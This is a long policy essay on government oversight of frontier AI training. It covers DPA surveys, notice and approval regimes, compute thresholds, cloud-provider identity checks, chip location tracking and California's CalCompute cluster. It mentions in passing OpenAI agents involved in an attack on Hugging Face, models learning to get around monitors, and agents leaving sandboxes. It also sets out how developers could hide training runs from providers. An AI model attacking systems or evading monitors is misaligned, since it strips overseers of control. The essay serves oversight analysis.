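BIS's power to survey developers comes from the DPA and doesn't depend on Biden's order. An earlier executive order delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS. The bureau could therefore send the leading developers another mandatory survey under its existing regulations, with the same questions about planned training runs and clusters. It would need a new regulation only to require reports without sending a survey each time. Repeating the survey every three months would get nearly the same result for developers the bureau knows about, but would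 miss any others.

The survey power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) will lapse before 2027 unless Congress renews it. Recent renewals of the act have been short. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Four sections of the act are permanent, according to the report's December 2025 edition, but the rest, including the section with the survey power, are temporary.

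On September 2, 2026, Trump signed a stopgap law whose extensions run to December 11, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). An August text of the stopgap from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a DPA extension, so the survey power probably expires then too. Another short extension is quite possible. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists one among the likely outcomes for the authorities that lapse in December, and notes that Congress still has to finish the annual defense bill, which carried a DPA extension the year before.

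The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would give the act a longer extension, to September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

### Using a defense-production law to monitor AI safety

The plan faces a serious legal objection, which is that Commerce was creating a permanent safety regulator without asking Congress. Congress wrote the DPA to make sure the country could produce what it needed for its defense. The act defines "national defense" as programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and a few other purposes, along with "any directly related activity". Testing whether a commercial chatbot deceives its testers doesn't obviously fit that list. The act's survey power is also meant for studies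 of industry, which normally end, while the proposed reports would have continued for as long as a company trained large models.

BIS tried to connect each question to defense. It argued that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can supply better models. It said the government also needs to know whether those models are reliable, because a failure in a weapon could kill someone, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS also wanted red-team results to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models, for instance to develop weapons.

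The government has a stronger case from the statute's text than from its history. The act gives the president broad power to obtain reports, records, inspections and testimony that the president considers "necessary or appropriate" to administer it. Congress has also widened the definition of national defense, as Levin (2025) told a House committee. Questions about clusters, chip counts and security resemble those in an ordinary industrial survey. The argument is weakest for red-team results, because a test of whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen reveals little about what American factories can produce. A court might well have allowed the questions about clusters, chips and security but not those about red-team results.

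Even a reading of the act that survives in court can have political consequences. According to McGinn, disagreements over spending DPA money on biofuels led to limits on the act's fund and on the president's power to delegate decisions. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* similarly says that the act's shifting uses raise questions for Congress about its scope and oversight. If Commerce used the survey power as its main tool for overseeing AI, Congress could narrow that power at the next renewal, and renewals now come every few months. A statute that expressly requires notice of large training runs would be much safer.

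### From notice to approval

No US federal law currently requires developers to give notice of a training run, but the European Union requires it within two weeks after a developer knows its model will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

Trump's current policy concerns finished or nearly finished models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber capabilities instead of a compute threshold.

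A developer's staff can start using a model months before it is thirty days from release. OpenAI never released the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so this part of the framework might not have applied to it. Developers can also ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, which could involve officials earlier, but this is voluntary.

Order 14409 also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause doesn't rule out a duty to report, because notifying the government is different from needing a license or approval. It also doesn't stop Congress from requiring approval.

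An earlier order could also lead to a federal reporting standard. In December 2025 the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The standard could cover training runs, though the instruction doesn't mention them. The commission mainly regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, so developers might challenge its authority over AI models, as they could have challenged BIS's.

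In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a requirement to notify the government of training runs could develop into a requirement to get approval for them. At first, a developer would tell the government about a planned run. Later, it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already write safety cases. The developer would describe the model's expected abilities, its own security and its testing plans, and independent assessors could review the document. Eventually, regulators might have to approve the run, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Belfield suggests that governments could enforce this by allowing only companies that comply to accumulate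 large numbers of advanced chips.

Each step requires more of the officials. They can receive a notice with an inbox and someone who reads it, but judging a safety case takes people who can tell whether a developer's forecast of its own model is reliable. Such forecasting is hard even for the developer. Rocket designers can calculate a trajectory before launch, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting whether a model will learn to get around its monitors.

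Mistakes also become more expensive when officials can delay a run. A notice about a harmless run takes some staff time, but the company would lose 72 million chip-hours if officials delayed the same run, on 100,000 chips, by 30 days. That time is worth $144 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The company could recover part of this by using the chips to serve customers during the delay. Even so, a regulator with weak evidence would probably approve nearly every run rather than impose a loss that large.

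Checks during training seem more promising than a single decision at the start. Belfield also envisages independent evaluations throughout training. If a regulator had tested OpenAI's agents halfway through, it could have looked at what they were doing, including their message board, instead of relying on a document from before the run. Evaluators would still need the advance notice to know that a run exists.

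### Training compute as a measure of capability

All of these proposals need a way to decide which runs matter. In a comment for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the 2024 rule's use of compute thresholds, and developments since then have strengthened that objection. Belfield concedes that compute-based rules would be much less attractive if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

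Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same ability from less compute. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model that took 10^26 operations to train using only 2.5 × 10^25, and would not have to report the training run.

One remedy is to count "effective compute", which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers as an alternative, alongside risk estimates and capability evaluations. The regulator multiplies the actual number of operations by the gain in efficiency since a base year. In the example, the gain is fourfold, so 2.5 × 10^25 operations count as 10^26 and the model is back at the threshold. But the gain varies by task, and developers keep many of their methods secret, so officials would often have to get the multiplier from the company they were trying to check.

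Reasoning at run time weakens the link in another way. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering. Producing one token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, though its training compute is the same. A regulator can't simply convert run-time compute into training compute, because the equivalence could vary with the task, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes. Running many copies of a model together has a similar effect. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a training notice wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI planned to run so many.

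A small model distilled from a larger one can fall below the reporting threshold because most of the compute went into training the larger model. If a developer spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on a small one distilled from it, only the first run is reportable. This matters less when one company trains both models, since officials already know about that company. But if a competitor trains its own small model on outputs bought through the large model's public service, officials may never learn about the competitor.

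Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, makes it unclear how to count a model's training compute. The 2024 proposal included reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but its threshold applied to "any AI model training run". Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning six months later. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 passes the 10^26 threshold, but the company could claim that it conducted two smaller runs that each fall below it. California's law avoids this by adding later training to the original total. A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's skill as an agent with a modest share of the total compute, so the most worrying change in a model may add little to the total.

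Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. Their main reply, also made in the California Report, is that a threshold is only a first filter and the alternatives become available too late. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* similarly supports using training compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

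I think the reply works for notices but not for approvals. A crude filter is acceptable when being caught in it takes a company 330 hours a year, but a filter used to decide whether a $144 million delay is justified has to be much better.

Outdated thresholds are usually handled by periodic revision, and the 2023 order told Commerce to update its figures regularly, but the two main trends call for opposite changes. Cheaper chips let more companies pass 10^26 with unremarkable models, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous models, which is a reason to lower it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only the few largest systems. That would keep the regulator's workload small, but the threshold already misses some efficient models and would then miss more.

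A revenue test, like the $500 million threshold in the state laws, spares small companies the more expensive duties, but revenue doesn't indicate danger. For advance notice, the planned cost of the training run would be a better second test, because a company that can pay for 100,000 chips can easily manage the small task of emailing a notice.

Capability tests are the most useful addition to compute thresholds. Order 14409 relies on one, Representative Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds based on them, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. A test of hacking skill would catch a distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 operations, if someone runs it. Under Order 14409, whether the test is run still depends on the developer, because it has no duty to tell the NSA that the model exists.

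## Cloud providers and chips as sources of information on compute

Even a developer that tells no one about a new model has to rent or buy chips. If it rents them, the cloud provider's bills show how many it used and for how long. If it buys them, the seller has a record of the sale. Officials can use these records to check what a developer has declared, or to find one that has declared nothing.

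Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that its model took 0.9 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the EU threshold, when the real figure was 3 × 10^25. The Commission can demand the developer's logs, but those logs come from the company being checked. A cloud provider usually has less reason to lie about a customer's usage, and it needs accurate records to bill for it.

### Identity checks for large customers

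In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US cloud providers check their largest customers much as banks do. The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into total operations. Before a customer crossed a threshold, initially about the compute used to train GPT-4, the provider would verify the company's registration, its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. The customer would also explain in general terms what the compute was for.

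The provider would keep these records and would report a customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include unclear funding, links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. An ordinary American developer might show none of these signs, and officials would then learn about it only if they asked the provider.

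Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access. Most of the training could be over by then, but a company has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff to rent thousands of linked chips, so the provider usually knows the size of the order in advance.

Banking history suggests that such a rule needs penalties. From 1972, US banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reports then rose sharply, but customers also began splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

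*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes further roles for providers, including record keeper and verifier. A record keeper stores usage data that investigators can request later. If the dialysis clinic traced its intruder to an address at a cloud provider, for instance, the provider could look up which customer was using that machine at the time. A verifier compares a customer's usage with its declarations. It could also refuse to start a very large rental until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

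### What a provider can see

Cloud providers can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading its code or data. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect technical measurements to keep their services running well.

| Information | What it reveals | How a customer could disguise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address and payment details | Who is renting | Shell companies or false details |
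| Bills showing chip type, number and hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all with one provider |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips were busy and working together | By changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity counters on the chips, which only some providers collect | Roughly how many operations the chips performed | By changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
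| Code, training data and model | Exactly what the customer did | Providers normally can't look |

A large training run in 2024 was recognizable because tens of thousands of chips worked at a fairly constant rate and exchanged data with one another in regular bursts, with little traffic to or from the internet. When a company serves a model to users, requests arrive from outside all day and usually rise and fall with working hours.

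Researchers have trained software to recognize such patterns. One classifier that Heim and colleagues cite reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten types of model, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Researchers mostly ran the jobs in such datasets themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so the results may not carry over to a commercial data center. Even 95% accuracy could be too low, because if a provider ran 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were reportable training runs, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms.

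The patterns also change with training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks look much like ordinary use, and an agent that practices on websites may create a lot of outside traffic. A classifier built on the 2024 pattern could mistake this training for a company serving customers.

### From a rental record to an estimate

In a hypothetical record, a customer rents 48,000 linked chips for 60 days, from June 1 to July 30. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The provider's network data show steady traffic among all the chips on 51 of those days.

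Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so the most the customer could have used is:

48,000 × 10^15 × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

If utilization was between 30% and 50%, the total falls to between 0.75 and 1.24 × 10^26. Counting only the 51 days of joint work reduces it again:

| Evidence | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- |
| Bill only, chips at peak speed | At most 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Bill, with 30–50% utilization | 0.75–1.24 × 10^26 |
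| Bill and network traffic | 0.63–1.06 × 10^26 |
| The same, if the customer used 8-bit numbers | 1.3–2.1 × 10^26 |
| Chip counters averaging 3.8 × 10^14 operations per second, accurate to within 5% | 0.76–0.84 × 10^26 |

The provider's best estimate from the bill and the traffic data is about 0.85 × 10^26 operations, give or take 25%. That range includes 10^26, so the provider can't tell whether the run passed it, and not knowing whether the run used 8-bit numbers makes the estimate much more uncertain. The provider can answer both questions with the counters, which record the work actually done.

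Suppose the developer declares only 0.6 × 10^26. The declaration could still be honest, because training software often saves memory by discarding the results of the forward pass and calculating them again later. This adds about 2 operations per parameter and token to the usual 6, so the chips perform 0.8 × 10^26 operations on a run that counts as 0.6 × 10^26 under the standard formula. Officials would have to specify which figure they want.

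The customer may also have abandoned a first attempt and started again. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total usage can be two to four times the compute used for the final model. A provider's figure is therefore best read as an upper limit. It would be easily enough to catch a developer that declared 0.9 × 10^25 for this run, but not to settle whether the run used 0.95 × 10^26 or 1.05 × 10^26.

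The assumptions behind compute estimates also affect which customers officials choose to examine. Heim and colleagues suggest that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. At the H100's 16-bit peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, that many chips would deliver 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26 over the same period and at the same utilization. An official who looked only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss one who used 38,000 for such a run.

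### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for foreign customers of US cloud providers. The text, which Justia (2024) reproduces, relies on a law on economic emergencies and two executive orders, one that President Trump signed in January 2021 (Executive Order 13984) and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Providers would have had to run a "Customer Identification Program" and verify who was behind each foreign account. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have had to do the same, according to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*.

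Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This would have let the government learn about training runs without relying on the developer. The proposal didn't cover American customers, because developers in the US were to report their own runs.

The identity checks, by contrast, covered *all* foreign customers, including small businesses that only host a website on an American cloud. Heim and colleagues note criticism that the checks would threaten privacy and make US providers less competitive while doing little to stop hackers. They would limit checks to customers with enough compute for frontier AI.

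Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists it as not enacted. The duty to report training runs came from the revoked 2023 order, but a March 2025 notice in the Federal Register still cites the 2021 order behind the identity checks. Commerce could probably revive those checks more easily than the reports on training.

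In January 2026, the Commerce Department included a much narrower know-your-customer duty in its conditions for exporting certain AI chips to China. The rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its own users to prevent unauthorized remote access. Nvidia has since stopped selling the chips it had licenses for, so the duty may currently produce little information.

### Remote access to chips abroad

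US export controls traditionally apply to the physical chip. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could still rent one in Malaysia, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud computing as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS, the department's export-control bureau, require licenses for remote access and penalize violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In mid-November it still hadn't passed the Senate, as ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports.

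BIS did not wait for the bill before issuing an interim rule, which has been in force since November 19. The rule regulates shipments of the chips, which BIS already controls, and makes the license depend on who will use them. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will support a data center that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

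"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The chip in the rental example scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. Because TPP includes the bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 plan for cluster reports. The threshold is also very low, since 750 chips at 40% utilization would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

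Exporters and data centers now have to find out who ultimately uses the machines, and they give BIS some of this information when they apply for licenses. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS also counts linked data centers together, so an owner can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) adds that the rule rescinds the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world.

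The interim rule and the bill are aimed mainly at China. Officials would not learn from either that an American company had begun a large training run in Texas.

### Locating chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking that advanced chips sent abroad haven't reached countries such as China. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026.

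Commerce could choose among inspections, statements by companies and location signals. One type of location signal relies on the speed of light. A server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip appear farther away, but can't make it appear closer without copying the key.

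In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't comment on his account.

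In early December Nvidia announced that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. This is good evidence that tracking is practical for cooperative customers, but much weaker evidence that it would work on smugglers, who could disconnect the chips or tamper with the software.

An owner who knows the date of an inspection can move chips back for the day. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. The same version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

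Congress may pass the bill as part of the annual defense act, which had not yet passed in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said at the time that congressional leaders had approved including both the bill and the AI Overwatch Act, which contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Some form of the remote-access restrictions could therefore become law even if the Senate never votes on the bill separately.

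### Gaps in the records

A cloud provider can report independently on a developer's compute use only if the two are separate companies. Google trains models in its own data centers, and other developers have close financial ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues warn of strong incentives to collude on false reports in such cases. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and a registry of chip sales. A registry would show how many chips a company owns, and the electricity supplier could confirm whether a site was running, but neither source would distinguish training from serving users.

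A customer can also split a training run among providers. If it ran a quarter of a 1.2 × 10^26-operation run with each of four providers, one after another, each would count only 3 × 10^25 operations, too few to reach Egan and Heim's 50% warning for a threshold of 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer that rents 100,000 chips for nine days stands out even if it then leaves.

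Providers could find such customers more reliably by comparing lists, but competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what providers may share. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

Customers who dislike the checks can go to a provider in another country. The US can reach some foreign providers through its control over chip exports, but a demand for data held in Frankfurt may conflict with European privacy law. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which could then share some information with the US government.

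Even measurements that contain no code can be commercially sensitive. A competitor could infer from a sudden rise in usage that a new model was coming, and some cloud providers compete with their customers. The provider could keep detailed measurements itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers, but officials would depend on the provider to judge what is suspicious.

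### Proving what a chip computed

A developer could use its chips to prove a specific claim about a training run without revealing anything else. Many modern AI chips have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that keeps code and data hidden even from the owner of the machine. The developer loads its program there, and the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code. The chip then signs the fingerprint and an agreed result, such as the number of operations, with a key that the manufacturer built in. An official can check the signature without seeing the model.

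By 2024, cloud providers were offering the protected hardware, and organizations were developing software to audit models with it. But Heim and colleagues wrote that year that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that work on verifying training was less advanced than work on auditing finished models. One published method for checking training data required the developer to reveal sensitive information to the verifier.

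| Claim to check | Method | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Billing records | Routine |
| Where a chip is | Location software | Nvidia announced a requirement for some foreign customers in December 2026 |
| Whether a job was training | Traffic and power patterns | Tested in research, mostly under simplified conditions |
| How much compute a run used, with proof from the chip | Trusted hardware | Early research as of 2024 |
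| That a developer has no other chips | Sales records and inspections | No complete system |

The last claim is the hardest, because a signature proves what one chip did and nothing about chips that never reported.

### Verifying a negotiated slowdown

Suppose the US and China agreed that, for a year, no company in either country would start a training run above 10^26 operations. Each government might prefer that both comply, but would fear that the other was training in secret and gaining a lead. If neither could check, a rumor of cheating could end the agreement. An agreement among companies has the same problem on a smaller scale.

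The checks would have to be frequent. Since 100,000 chips can complete the forbidden run in 29 days, inspectors who came every three months could find out about it two months after it ended. Inspectors would also need a very accurate count of chips. If a country had two million and inspectors missed 2.5% of them, the 50,000 uncounted chips could complete the run in about 58 days.

American laws alone can't supply that count. The Chip Security Act wouldn't cover chips that stay in the US or chips that China makes itself, so each side would have to declare its own stock and let the other inspect it. Heim and colleagues observe that both governments would have strong incentives to misuse any access they got through such oversight. Trusted hardware could limit what inspectors learn, but China would have to believe that American manufacturers hadn't kept copies of the keys, and the US would have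 to believe the same of Chinese manufacturers.

A cap on training runs also requires inspectors to know what busy chips are doing, since companies would still be using chips to serve users. An agreement to switch some clusters off would be easier to verify. A site with 100,000 running chips uses well over 100 megawatts, so a meter on its power line would show within minutes if someone turned them back on. But governments would probably find this agreement harder to negotiate, because the companies would lose the income from those chips.

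## CalCompute: California's plan for public computing

Besides requiring incident reports, SB 53 creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster for researchers and small companies. University and government testers could use the cluster to check developers' claims about their models, though it wouldn't let the state monitor private training runs. By early December 2026 the design work had apparently not begun, because it depends on money that lawmakers don't seem to have provided.

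CalCompute was proposed before the reporting rules. The vetoed SB 1047 included plans for it in 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) covers an early text of the successor bill, SB 53, to which legislators later added incident reporting. That may be why the final act doesn't connect the cluster to the office that receives the reports.

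### What the consortium must design

The consortium belongs to the Government Operations Agency, which coordinates the state's purchasing, technology and personnel. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives it 14 unpaid members:

| Members | Appointed by |
| --- | --- |
| 4 from the University of California (UC), other academic institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
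| 4 experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 from labor organizations whose workers AI affects | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 from stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

The agency must send the consortium's framework to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The framework must cover:

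- the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- its governance and daily operation
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it
- any proposed partnerships or contracts with outside organizations
- ways to give priority to current public employees

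The statute requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", so the state probably couldn't satisfy the law just by renting computing time from Amazon. It also requires staff to run the machines and help people use them. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within UC, which could then accept private donations for it. Nothing in the statute bars AI developers from donating, so a company could help pay for the machines that researchers use to test its models. The framework could recommend a ban on such gifts.

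Even a finished framework would only be a plan, and the legislature would still have to decide whether to build the cluster and how to pay for it. The Economic Security Project, which supported the bill, nevertheless announced that the law "creates CalCompute".

### No money and no members

The CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it. Until then, the consortium does not legally exist, and the January deadline arguably binds nobody.

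The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group that is nominating candidates for the 14 seats, wrote in 2026 that the state had not appointed anyone and needed an appropriation first. The California State Assembly's *Agenda Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration* (April 2026) lists no request for CalCompute. The only SB 53 request it lists is from the Department of Technology, for one permanent position and $360,000 for temporary help.

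The enacted budget doesn't seem to have changed this. *General Government and Statewide Issues*, the California State Budget's summary of spending for 2026–27, includes $1 million to expand Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, but nothing for CalCompute, though a summary can omit small items. The entry in California's register of official reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the January deadline but no filed framework. There is no public sign of a meeting or an official draft either.

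Legislators may still receive a report about CalCompute in January. A nonprofit that calls itself CalCompute is raising money to write the framework "as called for by Senate Bill 53" and plans to deliver it by the deadline. The group acknowledges that it isn't a government agency, but it claims a "mandate" that the statute gives only to the consortium. Its research could help the consortium's members if the state appoints them.

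California's colleges and universities may build their own AI infrastructure before the state builds CalCompute. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. UC is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. These plans are mainly meant to provide cheaper and more private alternatives to products like ChatGPT. In late November UC also announced another deal with OpenAI to give ChatGPT to its students. This makes CalCompute's preferred host a customer of a company that its researchers might want to test.

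### How much compute a test needs

The argument for CalCompute as an oversight tool is that universities and agencies don't have enough compute to test developers' claims independently, and a public cluster would provide it. The California Assembly analysis of the bill described the cluster's purpose as "to support AI research and safety testing". The statute itself doesn't mention testing. Its stated goal for CalCompute is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" through research, innovation and wider access to computing.

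California has no official cost estimate, since the framework is supposed to provide one. New York's Empire AI, a public computing project run by a group of universities, is a rough guide to the cost. An opinion article in CalMatters (2025) puts Empire AI's cost at $400 million. If California spent the same amount, and each chip cost $50,000 including its share of the servers, network and building, CalCompute would have 8,000 chips. That is 8% of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, and the largest private sites are bigger than that cluster.

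With chips of the same speed, CalCompute would perform 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second in training. A run of 10^26 operations would take the whole cluster about a year, compared with 29 days on 100,000 chips. California couldn't use it to compete with frontier developers, but testing a model takes far less compute than training one.

Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 1,000 tasks and lets it try each one ten times, and the agent writes a million tokens per attempt. That makes 10^10 tokens. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so the whole test takes:

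10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^21 operations

Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training models, so this estimate assumes they reach only 10% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The test would then need about 5,600 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $11,000, close to the $10,000 that the nonprofit wants for renting compute, partly to evaluate models.

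| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of CalCompute's year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test an agent on 1,000 tasks, ten times each | 2 × 10^21 | 5,600 | $11,000 | 0.008% |
| Run 1,200 agents for six days, each writing 50 tokens per second | 6 × 10^21 | 17,000 | $35,000 | 0.02% |
| Train ten small models to compare safety methods | 1.2 × 10^23 | 83,000 | $170,000 | 0.1% |
| Train one model at the SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 99% |

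(The small models have 10 billion parameters each and train on 200 billion tokens. The last two rows assume 40% utilization.)

The second row roughly matches the scale of the group of OpenAI agents that exchanged messages around the attack on Hugging Face. Real tests can cost several times more than these estimates, because agents also have to read long documents and testers repeat runs that fail. Even at ten times the estimate, the first test would cost $110,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of the training run.

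A laboratory testing a closed model may need almost no chips of its own, because it can pay to use the developer's public service, which runs the model on the developer's machines. A public cluster is more useful for testing open-weight models, which the laboratory can run and modify itself.

CalCompute would help most with testing developers' claims about training. A developer might claim, for example, that a new training method makes agents less likely to leave a sandbox. Researchers could train five small models with the method and five without it, then compare them. This would take 54 days on 64 chips but about ten hours on all of CalCompute. The results might not carry over to a much larger model, but they would be evidence independent of the developer.

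### What researchers already have

California's academic researchers have some compute, though little by the standards of frontier training. CENIC AIR, a computing network for the state's universities and colleges, had 1,044 graphics chips at more than 20 campuses in March 2026, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026). The colleges own the machines, and the center and its partner CENIC operate them.

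In theory, 1,044 chips could finish the 1,000-task test in less than six hours, but they serve many users and are spread across campuses, with an average of about 50 on each. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips have to exchange data constantly, which works badly when they are on different campuses. A researcher at a college with eight chips can't run such a model without borrowing a larger machine.

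The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) already helps researchers get computing, data and models from federal and private providers. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and it has since supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. More than 25 companies and other private partners have taken part.

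NAIRR uses existing machines, so it could start without first building a large cluster. California insists on an owned platform, which makes CalCompute slower and more expensive to build but would also make it less dependent on companies. Neither program has secure funding, and Congress has not made NAIRR permanent. NAIRR does have a new operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego will lead, so UC already has some of the staff and experience that SB 53 requires for CalCompute.

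NAIRR is weaker evidence that public compute improves oversight. MeriTalk describes NAIRR as a program for research, education and training, and doesn't mention it being used to test frontier developers' claims. Some of the 800 projects may well study AI safety, but a program with hundreds of projects has to divide its machines among them. If CalCompute split 8,000 chips equally among 800 projects, each would get ten, too few to hold the trillion-parameter model.

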